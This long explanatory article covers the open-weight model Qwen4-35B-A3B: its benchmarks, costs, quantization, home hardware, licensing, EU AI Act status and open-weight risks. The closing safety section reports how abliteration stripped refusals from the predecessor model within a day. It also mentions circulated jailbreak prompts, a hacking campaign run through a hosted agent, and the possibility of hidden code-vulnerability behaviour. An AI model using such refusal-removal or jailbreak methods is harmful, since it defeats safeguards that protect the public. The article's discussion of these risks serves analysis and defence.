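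The index also tests mainly English text. Artificial Analysis tests images and other languages separately. Qwen4-35B-A3B beat Flash-Next on video and probably on charts, so the index may overstate the gap between them for someone who works mostly with images.

### Where 24.7 places the model

Qwen4-35B-A3B did clearly better than other models that people can run at home. 智东西 reports that its rounded score of 25 was five points above those of Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling 2 Mini and Nanbeige4.3-33B. Some much larger models are not far ahead, including Inkling 2 Small, whose index score appears in Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026).

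| Model | Main or total parameters | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Inkling 2 Small | 594 billion | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 125 billion | 28.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | undisclosed | 28 |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 24.7 |
| Ling-3.2-air | 124 billion | 23 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 20 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 26 billion | 20 |

Remarkably, a model with 3 billion active parameters comes within two points of one with a trillion parameters. But the best closed models of late 2026 are well ahead of both it and the models just above it. Its score of 24.7 out of 100 also means it fails most of the index's tasks, which testers chose to be difficult for the strongest models.

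智东西 describes the model as the highest-scoring one with fewer than 150 billion parameters. This is true only if Flash-Next's n-gram table counts towards its size, because Flash-Next scored almost four points higher and is under that limit without the table. 智东西 also says that the model scored higher than any other with fewer than 5 billion active parameters, which is true whether or not the table is counted.

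Scores from different versions of the index aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* lists a score of 52 for that model on version 4.1.1, which had easier tests. The model then ranked first among 135 open models of its size class. On the current version, it scores about 20. Comparing the old 52 with the new model's 24.7 would wrongly suggest that Alibaba's small models had become much worse. Inkling 2 Small's 31, from early November, is almost certainly on the newer scale, because on the old one a model with 594 billion parameters would be far below Qwen3.8-27B.

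### What a task costs

智东西 reports that an average task in the index cost $0.55 with Qwen4-35B-A3B at the highest effort. Inkling 2 Mini cost $0.59, and Qwen3.8-27B cost about six times as much as Qwen4-35B-A3B, roughly $3.30.

Alibaba charges $0.36 per million output tokens and a sixth of that for input, according to 박정환. If Artificial Analysis paid these prices, its average of $0.55 per task would buy about 1.5 million output tokens. The model must have written fewer than that, because some of the money paid for input.

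Input can be a large part of an agent's bill. In each round of work, the model reads everything so far, decides on a step and receives the result. If every round adds 2,000 tokens, the text is 200,000 tokens long after 100 rounds, but the model has received 2,000 + 4,000 + … + 200,000 tokens of input, or about 10.1 million. With 50 rounds, the total is about 2.6 million, roughly a quarter as much.

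This is why fewer rounds, which Alibaba lists as an improvement in Qwen4, can save a great deal. Reusing the stored cache makes the saving smaller. 智东西 puts the price of reused input at 0.02 yuan per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price.

The sixfold saving over Qwen3.8-27B is weaker evidence for Alibaba's other claim, that the new models write shorter reasoning. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model and needs seven to nine times as much computation per token. If prices followed computation, cheaper tokens alone could explain the saving, even if the new model wrote as many of them.

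The older model, Qwen3.8-27B, generated 160 million output tokens when Artificial Analysis ran it through the older index, compared with a median of 43 million for models of its class. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, reports that the model took 21 minutes to write the code for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle. It wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning and 3,223 tokens of code. Willison was using a 4-bit version on a laptop and a small NVIDIA workstation. Earlier, with a context limit of 8,192 tokens, the model had used up the entire window thinking about simple problems.

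### Reasoning effort

Willison's result came from the model's default reasoning effort, xhigh, which was also the highest. Effort settings are now standard in new models. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, notes that each size of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had five or six. The setting usually reaches the model as a short instruction in the prompt, and the model learns during post-training how much reasoning each instruction calls for.

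According to Unsloth, Qwen4-35B-A3B's xhigh reasoning setting is for complex tasks where quality matters most, high (the default) is for common tasks, and low is for fast answers. Even with reasoning on, the model may answer immediately if a task seems simple. The lower default should spare most users a wait like Willison's. However, Artificial Analysis measured the index score of 24.7 at xhigh, so people who keep the default may get weaker performance than that score indicates.

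Less reasoning effort nearly always saves time on a single question. Unsloth warns that it may not for agents, because it can lead to more failures and retries.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A task has 20 steps, and one wrong step ruins it, in which case the agent starts again. At low effort, the model writes 500 tokens per step and gets 95% of the steps right. At high effort, it writes 1,000 tokens per step and gets 99% right. The chance of completing all 20 steps is $0.95^{20}$, or 36%, at low effort and $0.99^{20}$, or 82%, at high effort. If an attempt takes $T$ tokens and succeeds with probability $p$, the agent writes on average

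$$\frac{T}{p}$$

tokens before it succeeds. That is 10,000 / 0.36, or about 28,000, at low effort and 20,000 / 0.82, or about 24,000, at high effort. Although each attempt takes twice as many tokens, high effort is cheaper overall.

The result depends on the length of the task. With five steps instead of 20, the model has a 77% chance of success at low effort and writes about 3,200 tokens, compared with 95% and about 5,300 tokens at high effort. Low effort is the better choice for these shorter tasks. In practice, agents often repair a mistake instead of starting again, which reduces the work lost to errors, but only if the agent detects them.

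### Training for long tasks and visual code

According to 박정환's summary of the model card, Alibaba studied the workflows of knowledge workers in depth to train the model for long agent tasks. 智东西 adds that the team concentrated on the model's ability to carry on through many steps and to deliver a finished result.

The second of these addresses a common failure, in which a model works through the steps of a task but doesn't deliver anything. Inkling 2 Mini, for example, tends to read code without changing it. Training that rewards only the finished product, such as a spreadsheet with the right totals, discourages this.

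Alibaba's results suggest the agent training worked, but unevenly. The model beat Flash-Next on AutomationBench-AA, whose tasks follow set procedures in office software, but lost to it on APEX Agents, which tests more specialised professional work. It's unclear how much of the model's lead over Qwen3.8-27B came from the agent training, because the architecture also changed.

Alibaba also emphasises code with visible results, such as games. This is harder to train and measure than ordinary programming, because a program can check a function's output automatically, but how good a game looks is a matter of judgement. None of the nine tests in the table above measures this skill directly, so the evidence for it comes mainly from individual trials.

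### Trials by users

智东西 gave the model a more demanding version of the task Willison had given its predecessor. It asked for a web page with a 3D animation of a pelican riding a bicycle, drawn in SVG, a format that describes pictures as shapes in code. The model wrote a complete page in which the background had convincing depth and the camera seemed to move, but the pelican and bicycle still looked like flat illustrations. The model had created the impression of space by moving flat layers at different speeds, without any 3D objects.

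The outlet's other trial, the animated cartoon of a crowded hearing, tested image reading and coding together, so the cartoon's crude details are hard to interpret. The model may have seen finer details in the photograph but been unable to draw them in code.

A developer featured by 智东西 used the model to make a 3D scene of trees in the style of an old video game. The scene used Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many soft spots of colour. The developer found the model clearly better at this than Inkling 2 Mini. These trials show what the model can produce, but each is a single attempt, and people are more likely to share good results than bad ones.

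박정환 describes a more systematic trial by Hugging Face, whose team trained a small LoRA addition to make the model better at sorting security alerts. The team used two NVIDIA H200 processors and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model tries each task several times and training strengthens the attempts that did better than the group's average. The team then tested three versions on 12 CyberDefense Bench tasks that it had not used in training.

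| Version | Tasks passed out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original model | 4 |
| After 50 updates | 6 |
| After 100 updates | 3 |

The training reward kept rising slightly, but the version trained longest passed the fewest tasks. Hugging Face therefore advises developers to choose among versions with a separate test rather than by training reward. All three results are compatible with no change in ability, because there were only 12 tasks. A model with a one-in-three chance of passing each would pass four on average, and anything from two to six would be unremarkable.

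## Running the model on one's own hardware

The 16-bit version of Qwen4-35B-A3B takes up 106 GiB, more than three times the memory of an RTX 5090, a high-end gaming card. People who run the model at home therefore use quantized weights, which have fewer bits each, and usually keep the n-gram table off the graphics card, which slows the model only slightly.

### Rounding a block of weights

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so quantization software divides the weights into small blocks and stores a separate scale for each block. Every weight becomes a whole number from −8 to 7, and multiplying that number by the block's scale gives roughly the original weight.

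The next table shows an invented block of four weights. At 4 bits, the scale is 0.1, so that the largest weight becomes 7. At 2 bits, only the integers from −2 to 1 are available, and the scale is 0.7.

| Original weight | 4-bit number | Restored | 2-bit number | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

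If the input to each weight is 1, the original block outputs 0.51, the 4-bit block 0.5 and the 2-bit block 0.7. The 4-bit errors are small and partly cancel, while 2-bit rounding sets three of the four weights to zero.

Blocks have to be small because one large weight reduces the precision of the other weights in its block. If this block also contained a weight of 7, the 4-bit scale would rise to 1, and 0.12 and −0.33 would both round to zero.

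The scales also take up space. When each block of 32 weights shares one 16-bit scale, each weight takes 4 + 16/32 = 4.5 bits. This matches the 4-bit n-gram table in Unsloth's files, which has 20.5 billion parameters and takes up 11.5 GB.

### File sizes and what rounding costs

Unsloth publishes versions of the model at seven quantization levels. The sizes below include the main model and the drafting module but not the n-gram table, which stays on disk. The last column shows each size divided by the two components' combined 37 billion parameters.

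| Label | Size without the n-gram table | Average bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1-bit | 9.8–10.8 GB | 2.1–2.3 |
| 2-bit | 11.9–16.1 GB | 2.6–3.5 |
| 3-bit | 17.2–19.4 GB | 3.7–4.2 |
| 4-bit | 20.5–24.7 GB | 4.4–5.3 |
| 5-bit | 25.9–27.8 GB | 5.6–6.0 |
| 6-bit | 29.2–30.5 GB | 6.3–6.6 |
| 8-bit | 40.5 GB | 8.8 |

The averages exceed the labels because of the scales, and because Unsloth stores the most sensitive parts of the model with more bits than the rest. InsiderLLM found that the table's file is identical in all of Unsloth's versions up to 4 bits. Going from 4 bits to 1 therefore shrinks only the main model, and even the smallest download is over 21 GB.

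Unsloth reports that its latest quantization method makes models 10–15% more accurate than other quantized versions of the same size, but this comparison doesn't show how much accuracy the models lose when quantized. One way to measure that loss is top-1 agreement, the share of positions at which the quantized model and the original assign the highest probability to the same next token.

Aleinikov reports that UD-IQ4_XS, the 4-bit version that Unsloth recommends for 24 GB machines, keeps 95.2% of the original's "reasoning accuracy". The figure may instead be top-1 agreement, the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. If the models disagreed independently at 4.8% of positions, they would write the same 32 tokens in a row only 21% of the time. But many disagreements are harmless, for example when "large" and "big" are almost equally probable.

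Top-1 agreement is a poor measure of quality, as a different 4-bit version shows. RigBase's *2x RTX 3090* (2026), a page on a site that collects speed measurements, reports 92.7% top-1 agreement for this version. Its average loss on six texts was 0.979, slightly better than the 0.987 of Alibaba's own 8-bit version. Six texts are too few to conclude that rounding improved the model, but the changed predictions evidently weren't worse on average.

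Tests on complete tasks are more informative, and the best so far used a model from the previous generation. *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations* (Migdał, 2026) compared Unsloth's quantized versions of the dense Qwen3.8-27B. The 17 GB 4-bit version matched the 55 GB original on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The 6.2 GB 1-bit version did no better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and longer reasoning made its results worse.

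Qwen4-35B-A3B probably follows the same pattern, with little loss at 4 bits and a collapse somewhere below that. It could be more sensitive than the dense model, because a small rounding error can make a router pick a different expert. Small errors can also add up more over a long agent task than in a short quiz.

### A memory budget for a 24 GB card

A "24 GB" graphics card has 24 GiB of memory, which is 25.8 GB in the units Unsloth uses for its files. Besides the weights, the card must hold the KV cache, buffers for intermediate results and, for image input, the vision encoder. The next table includes 1 GB each for the encoder and the buffers. At 16 bits, the cache and the indexer's keys take about 21,100 bytes per token if Qwen4-35B-A3B has the same key-value heads as its predecessor.

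| | Smallest 4-bit version | UD-Q4_K_M, a larger 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Memory on the card | 25.8 GB | 25.8 GB |
| Weights | 20.5 GB | 23.7 GB |
| Vision encoder | 1.0 GB | 1.0 GB |
| Working buffers | 1.0 GB | 1.0 GB |
| Left for the cache | 3.3 GB | 0.1 GB |
| Context with a 16-bit cache | about 155,000 tokens | about 5,000 tokens |
| Context with an 8-bit cache | about 300,000 tokens | about 10,000 tokens |

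With a 16-bit cache, the smaller version can use about 15% of the million-token window. Its weights take up 3.2 GB less, which leaves room on the card for a long book instead of only a few pages, so it is usually the better choice for long texts.

These estimates are somewhat high. InsiderLLM ran UD-Q4_K_M on an RTX 3090 with a 32,768-token context and no images, which used 22.5 GiB (24.2 GB) of the card's memory. The table's method gives 25.4 GB for the same setup. Part of the difference may come from the drafting module, which Unsloth includes in the file but llama.cpp loads only on request.

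By this measurement, the card still had room for about 76,000 more tokens. The smallest 4-bit version would then have room for roughly 260,000 tokens, a quarter of the context window, if nothing else used the card's memory. In practice, the display and other programs use some of it.

A full window with a 16-bit cache needs about 22 GB for the cache and the indexer's keys. With the smallest 4-bit weights, the encoder and the buffers, the total is nearly 45 GB. A Mac with 64 GB could in principle hold this, because its CPU and GPU share the same memory.

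The RTX 3090 processed short prompts at 4,614 tokens per second. At that speed, reading a million tokens would take almost four minutes. It would actually take longer, because the speed had already fallen to 4,125 tokens per second after 8,192 tokens.

### Other home machines

Two RTX 3090 cards allow a context much closer to the full window. A developer known as Tech2wild ran the model on a pair with vLLM, and according to RigBase, the cache had room for 386,103 tokens at 16 bits and 684,195 at 8 bits. With the context limit set to 491,520 tokens, the model found all three needles hidden in a text of 420,000 tokens in about a minute.

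In that setup, the cards used some 21 GB beyond the weights, though by the same estimate a cache of 386,103 tokens takes only about 8 GB. vLLM probably reserved most of the 21 GB for other purposes. The cache could instead be larger than the predecessor's dimensions suggest, but this is unlikely because in InsiderLLM's tests with llama.cpp, the card needed only 0.2 GiB more with a 32,768-token context than with an 8,192-token one.

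The recipe that 박정환 describes for the RTX 5090 is more restrictive, although the card has 32 GB. It uses SGLang and an outside developer's version of the model in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for recent NVIDIA chips. The download is 44 GiB. The n-gram table goes into the computer's ordinary memory, which needs about 25 GiB free, and the recipe limits the cache to 32,768 tokens.

A cache of that size takes only about 0.7 GB, so the limit probably comes more from SGLang's other memory needs than from the model. For a single user on this card, llama.cpp should allow much longer texts.

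Owners of smaller machines have to give up either speed or precision. InsiderLLM also tested an RTX 3060 with 12 GB, keeping the experts of 24 layers in system memory. The card used 11.3 GiB and generated 33.7 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read. For 18 GB machines, Unsloth suggests a 3-bit version with a short context. The weights of the recommended 4-bit version alone would exceed 18 GB, so Aleinikov's range of "18–24 GB" for that version is too optimistic at the lower end.

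Putting everything on the graphics card can slow the model down. When InsiderLLM forced the n-gram table onto the RTX 3090 along with a 1-bit version of the model, the speed dropped from 138.8 tokens per second to 2.25. The cause must be the software, because a graphics card can read sixteen short rows far too quickly to account for such a slowdown.

### Drafting and checking several tokens

A home graphics card spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Bartlett (2026), in *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting*, ran a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090. The model read a prompt at 1,540 tokens per second but wrote at only 44. Reading is faster because the card uses each weight for many tokens at once instead of fetching it again for each one.

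Multi-token prediction makes writing more like reading. Suppose the text so far is "The train to New York was":

1. The drafting module proposes the next three tokens, "late because of".
2. The main model processes all three in a single pass, as if they were part of a prompt. This gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position.
3. The program compares these with the drafts from left to right. The main model also favours "late" and "because", so the program accepts both.
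4. For the third token, the main model favours "the". The program rejects "of", writes "the" instead and discards any later drafts.

The program has written three tokens, "late because the", with one pass through the main model instead of three. If the main model had accepted all three drafts, the same pass would have supplied a fourth token. Each round produces at least one correct token, even if the main model rejects the first draft.

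If the program always writes the most probable token, the result is clearly the same as without drafting. Usually, though, it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which requires a more careful rule. Let $q$ be the probability that the drafting module gives to a token and $p$ the probability that the main model gives to it. The program accepts a draft with probability

$$\min\!\left(1, \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

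After a rejection, it randomly picks a replacement from the tokens to which the main model gives a higher probability than the drafting module does, with each token's chance proportional to that difference.

Suppose the main model gives "late" a probability of 60% and "full" 40%, while the drafting module gives them 80% and 20%. When the module drafts "late", the program accepts it with probability 0.6/0.8, or 75%, so "late" appears in 80% × 75% = 60% of cases. In another 20% of cases, the program rejects "late" and writes "full" instead. The module drafts "full" in the remaining 20%, and the program always accepts it. "Full" therefore appears 40% of the time, which matches the main model's probability.

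A bad drafting module makes writing slower but not worse, which is why vLLM (2026) describes the method as preserving the main model's behaviour.

### When drafting saves time

If a round produces $L$ tokens on average and takes $c$ times as long as writing one token normally, drafting changes the speed by a factor of

$$\frac{L}{c}$$

In Tech2wild's tests on two RTX 3090 cards, the module drafted one token per round, so $L$ could be at most 2. $L$ was 1.66 for prose and 1.89 for code, so the main model accepted 66% and 89% of the drafts. The model generated 163.8 tokens per second for prose and 187.1 for code, compared with about 118 without drafting. Both results imply that a round took about 1.2 times as long as an ordinary step, though the test without drafting used different prompts.

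A mixture-of-experts model gains less from drafting than a dense model does. A dense model reads the same weights whether it processes one token or several. In Qwen4-35B-A3B, two drafted tokens usually go to different experts, so the card may have to read nearly twice as many expert weights as it would for one token.

InsiderLLM found that drafting slowed the model to between 0.82 and 0.98 times its normal speed on a single RTX 3090 with llama.cpp. Drafting sped the model up considerably on the same type of card with vLLM, so much of the slowdown probably comes from llama.cpp's early support for the model. According to oaoage, Hugging Face measured a 22% speedup with a 4-bit version on an Apple M5.

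Drafting more tokens per round helps when the text is predictable. Tech2wild also tried DFlash2, a separate drafting model that proposes seven tokens at a time. With identical settings, it was 76% faster than the built-in module for code, but 5% slower for prose, where the main model rejected most of the drafts.

### Measured speeds

The next table shows how fast the model generates text for a single user on different machines. The figures for Apple chips come from RigBase's *Mac and MacBook local AI* (2026). The figure for the H200, a data-centre processor with 141 GB of memory, comes from oaoage's summary of Hugging Face's launch post.

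| Hardware | Weights | Drafting | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | not specified | on | about 330 |
| Two RTX 3090 | 4-bit | on | 164 (prose), 187 (code) |
| Apple M5 Max, 64 GB | 4-bit | on | 167 |
| RTX 3090 | 4-bit | off | 127 |
| Apple M5 Pro, 48 GB | 4-bit | on | 86 |
| Apple M1 Max, 64 GB | 4-bit | on | 78 |
| Apple M4, 32 GB | 3-bit | off | 44 |
| RTX 3060, some experts in ordinary memory | 4-bit | off | 34 |
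| Apple M5, 32 GB | 4-bit | on | 21 |

The tests used different programs and prompts, so small differences mean little. But the M1 Max, a 2021 laptop chip, was nearly four times as fast as the much newer basic M5. The Max chips read from memory much faster than the basic ones, which matters more here than the chip's age. The M5 was also slower than the M4, which ran a smaller 3-bit version. The M5 may have run short of memory, since the 4-bit weights leave little room on a 32 GB machine for the n-gram table and other programs.

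A server uses its hardware more efficiently when it handles many requests at once. With 64 simultaneous requests, the H200 generated about 2,660 tokens per second in total, eight times as many as with a single request. Each request ran at about 42 tokens per second, an eighth of the speed of a request running alone.

### Software on the first days

The GGUF files are the easiest way to start on an ordinary computer. Unsloth's page for them has instructions for llama.cpp, which runs from the command line, and for LM Studio and Jan, which have a chat window. Programmers can load the original weights with Hugging Face's Transformers library.

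Server support was usable but unfinished at release. According to the launch post, as quoted by らぼまる, the model runs on vLLM and SGLang "with their dedicated qwen4 images", which are ready-made software packages for this model. 박정환 reports that as of December 6, two days after the release, vLLM's developers had added the code to their main version but not yet to a regular release, and SGLang's developers hadn't merged theirs. The regular release of either program therefore couldn't run the model that weekend.

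A smaller problem, found by Unsloth, is that one plausible way of switching off the model's reasoning makes llama.cpp's server return an error, because another setting still enables reasoning. Unsloth reproduced the error on three machines and recommends using a different field in the request. The company is also working on a better quantization method for Qwen4, so the first measurements of speed and accuracy may soon be out of date.

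### The hosted service and the home computer

박정환 reports that Alibaba's hosting service, Qwen Cloud, charges $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.36 per million output tokens in its Singapore region. At 126.6 tokens per second, an RTX 3090 takes about 2.2 hours to generate a million tokens. If the computer draws 450 watts and electricity costs $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for this costs about $0.20. Processing a million input tokens from short prompts costs about half a cent.

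A heavy user's agents might read 10 million tokens and write 1 million on a typical day. Qwen Cloud would charge $0.96 for this, while the electricity to run the model at home would cost about $0.25. By saving $0.71 a day, the user would recover the price of an $800 graphics card in about three years. Someone who uses a tenth as much would need about 30 years. Qwen Cloud's discount for reused input would make both periods longer.

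The hosted price is low because many users share a server's hardware. At 2,660 tokens per second, an H200 generates a million tokens in just over six minutes. If renting one costs $3 an hour, a million tokens cost about $0.31, close to what Alibaba charges. Running the model at home therefore saves money mainly for people who already own a suitable computer.

A better reason is privacy. Prompts, documents and code stay on the user's machine, and the model works without an internet connection. Aleinikov recommends it for companies that want to check their source code for security problems without sending it to an outside service. But privacy also depends on the rest of the setup. If the user gives the model a web search tool, the search terms it sends can reveal confidential information.

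Aleinikov also suggests doing such checks with a million tokens of context on a 24 GB machine, which isn't realistic. By the budget above, a 16-bit cache on such a card can hold 155,000 to 260,000 tokens, or about 15,000 to 26,000 lines of code. For a larger codebase, the company would have to run the code through the model in parts or get more memory.

Users also gain control over the model. A hosting company can change a model, raise its price or withdraw it, while a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner replaces it. This matters to a company that has tested its software with one version, or to a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment years later. But the owner has to keep the surrounding software working and accept whatever accuracy and context length the hardware allows.

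## What open weights permit, and the safety questions they raise

People who download Qwen4-35B-A3B can retrain it, build products on it and share it. This freedom is much of the model's appeal, but it leaves Alibaba without most of the controls a company has over a hosted model.

### Open weights and open source

Many launch reports call the model open source, including one by 第一财经, which uses the Chinese term 开源. But the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a stricter definition for AI in October 2024. Under that definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it, and the developer must release what people need to do so.

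| What the definition requires | What Alibaba released |
|---|---|
| The weights, on open terms | All of them, under Apache 2.0 |
| The complete code for training and running the model | Code for running it only |
| Enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent model | General descriptions only |

The definition doesn't require developers to release the training data itself, partly because they often have no right to redistribute it. Some open-source advocates consider this too lenient. Qwen4-35B-A3B still doesn't meet the definition, because nobody could build an equivalent model from what Alibaba has published. "Open weights" is therefore the more accurate term. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, is one of the few language models released with their training data and code.

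The missing training data makes it harder to explain why the model behaves as it does. In an ordinary program, a programmer can look for the line of code that causes a fault, but this model consists of 57 billion numbers, and nobody outside Alibaba can trace a behaviour back to the text that produced it. Outsiders also can't check whether the training data included tasks from DeepSWE, on which the model did surprisingly well.

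Alibaba also doesn't seem to have released a base model, the version before post-training. The formats oaoage lists are all copies of the finished model, and Faisal mentions only an FP8 copy besides the full release. Researchers compare base models with finished ones to see what post-training changed. Base models rarely refuse requests, so withholding one makes misuse slightly harder.

### What the licence allows and requires

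Apache 2.0, a standard software licence, lets anyone run, copy, modify and sell the model, with no limit on the purpose or the number of users. A company may sell an improved version and keep its improvements secret.

The licence's conditions apply only to people who pass the model on. They have to include a copy of the licence, keep the existing copyright and attribution notices, and mark the files they changed. A company that runs the model on its own servers, even as a paid service, doesn't have to do any of this.

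The licence also covers any Alibaba patents that the released work would otherwise infringe, but a user who sues claiming that the model infringes a patent loses that protection. The licence includes no warranty and no right to use Alibaba's trademarks. Alibaba can't revoke it, but can release later models under different terms. Courts have yet to settle whether copyright protects weights. If it doesn't, the licence's conditions may be hard to enforce, but users would still be free to run the model.

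Qwen3.8-Flash-Next came with more complicated terms. *Upload-Versuch nach Peking*, from the German AI site KIberblick (2026), notes that Alibaba used its own Qwen Community License, which Hugging Face lists as "other". Custom licences like this often restrict large commercial users. An older one for Qwen2.5-72B, for example, required companies with more than 100 million monthly users to request separate permission. Constantin warned in August that Flash-Next's licence might not qualify for the open-source exemption in the EU's AI Act.

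### How the EU's AI Act treats the model

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025, but they exempt providers of free and open-source models from some duties.

| Duty of the provider | Applies to open-source models |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | No |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No |
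| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes |

A model qualifies only if its provider publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. According to guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a licence that forbids commercial use or limits the number of users doesn't qualify. The law allows the training code to stay secret, which the Open Source Initiative's definition does not. Qwen4-35B-A3B appears to meet the law's conditions.

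The exemptions don't apply if a model poses "systemic risk". Its provider then also has to test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The Commission uses $10^{23}$ operations as a rough threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose.

Alibaba hasn't published the figure for Qwen4-35B-A3B, but the number of active parameters allows an estimate. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, so for $D$ training tokens:

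$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times N_{\text{active}} \times D$$

With 3.8 billion active parameters, the model would reach $10^{23}$ training operations after 4.4 trillion tokens and $10^{25}$ after 439 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen3, its 2025 generation, on about 36 trillion tokens. Training Qwen4-35B-A3B on the same amount would take $8.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, about eight times the lower threshold and a twelfth of the higher one.

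This estimate leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning and for any training text that another model wrote, although the Commission counts both. If Qwen4-Max wrote such text, each token took about 142 billion operations. Qwen4-Max would have had to write about 65 trillion tokens, nearly twice the size of Qwen3's training set, to bring the small model above the higher threshold. The small model is therefore very probably a general-purpose model that is exempt as open source and not presumed to pose systemic risk. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it finds the model's abilities or reach significant enough.

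By the same formula, Qwen4-Max would reach $10^{25}$ operations after only about 23 trillion tokens. If Alibaba trained it on more than that, the model wouldn't have qualified for the exemptions even with open weights.

The unpublished figure also affects people who modify the model. Under the guidelines, they take on a provider's duties for their changes if these use more than a third of the original training computation. If they can't find out that figure, the limit is a third of $10^{23}$ operations. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The two H200 processors on which Hugging Face trained its small addition for security alerts would take about 16 months to reach that limit, assuming 400 trillion useful operations per second each.

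These rules concern the model itself. A company that uses it to screen job applicants, for example, has separate duties under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, regardless of the model's licence.

### Why open weights could be riskier

A language model, whether hosted or open-weight, could help someone write malicious software, run a fraud or produce a dangerous substance. The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse, watch for misuse and withdraw it. Critics of open weights argue that none of these controls is effective once someone has downloaded the model.

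Alibaba couldn't remove Qwen4-35B-A3B from circulation by deleting its own files. Unsloth had a converted copy on its Hugging Face account on release day, under the same irrevocable licence, and that copy would remain, along with those on private computers. There can be a great many copies. KIberblick reports that people downloaded Flash-Next, for example, more than three million times in its first two months. Alibaba can publish a corrected version if someone finds a serious fault, but it can't make anyone install it.

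Open weights also let developers quickly remove a model's refusals. Engenious, a company, reported how this happened to Qwen3.8-27B, the previous generation's dense model. Alibaba released it with safety training in place on Friday, August 14, and the next day an independent developer published a version that no longer refused requests. The developer used abliteration, a method that identifies the pattern in a model's internal vectors associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. By Monday, people had downloaded this version 4,285 times, and someone else was distributing prompts meant to achieve the same result without changing the weights.

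The download count doesn't show how many of these people wanted to do harm. Some users want such versions because models also refuse harmless requests, for example from novelists or security researchers. But the timeline is good evidence that refusals can't stop a determined user of an open model. Qwen4-35B-A3B has a different architecture, so the same method might need some changes. Ordinary retraining would work in any case, and Qwen's Hugging Face page includes a prompt for having a coding agent fine-tune the model.

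A more durable protection is to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, a study by the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Fortune covered the study in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The researchers removed texts related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models kept their other abilities and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, much more than models given only later safety training could resist.

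However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. This limit of filtering matters for a model that has a million-token window and can use a search engine, because someone who already has the relevant documents can put them in the prompt.

The developer also can't monitor how a downloaded model is used, though it is harder to judge how much this matters. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that it had detected a hacking campaign that used its hosted coding agent against about 30 organisations, and had banned the accounts involved. If the attackers had used a downloaded model, no outside company would have seen their requests. But the attackers had already broken into a few of their targets before Anthropic stopped them, so monitoring a hosted model limits misuse but doesn't prevent all of it.

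Owners of a downloaded model can still monitor what it does on their own machines. A business can log every command its agents issue. This protects the business from a badly behaved model or employee, but it doesn't protect anyone from an owner who intends harm.

### How much harm a model of this size could do

The arguments so far apply to any open model. How much they matter for Qwen4-35B-A3B depends on what it can do, especially what it adds to the tools people already have.

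Qwen4-35B-A3B probably adds little to difficult attacks. Its score of 21.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.1 suggests limited skill at the command-line work that an intrusion requires. Stan reports a score of 48.5 for Qwen4-Max on version 4.0 of the same test. Someone who wants a powerful model without a company's supervision can also use a much larger open one, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.

Qwen4-35B-A3B runs on an ordinary gaming computer, whereas Kimi K3 needs a server. Some misuse also depends more on volume than on skill. A fraudster who sends personalised messages to thousands of people needs a model that writes convincingly in many languages, and a small model can do that cheaply.

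General benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to dangerous abilities. The model clearly beat the much larger Flash-Next on medical questions, so a smaller model can know more than a larger one in some fields. Answering medical questions well doesn't mean the model could help someone build a biological weapon, but only tests designed to measure that ability could rule it out.

Any reassurance from the model's limits may be temporary. Alibaba's small models gained almost five points on the Artificial Analysis index in less than four months. Each release also stays available, so people can later retrain it with better methods or connect it to better tools.

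*The Batch*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejects the contrast between dangerous open models and safe closed ones. In *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, it accuses a few leading labs of promoting that contrast to present their own products as the defence. The labs' commercial interest is a good reason to examine their warnings closely, but it doesn't affect the evidence on recall and refusals, which comes from what people did with open models.

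Open weights also have safety benefits. Researchers can study a downloaded model's internal vectors, repeat a test thousands of times and publish results that others can check on exactly the same model. Hosted models rarely allow all of this. Open weights also help with privacy, especially for hospitals and law firms.

Inspecting a model has limits when its training data is secret. In a 2025 post on Qwen 3, Willison argued that nobody can conclusively rule out an open-weight model adding security holes to the code it writes. Researchers can test a model on many prompts, but a hidden behaviour might appear only on a prompt they didn't try.

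### Cohere's test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

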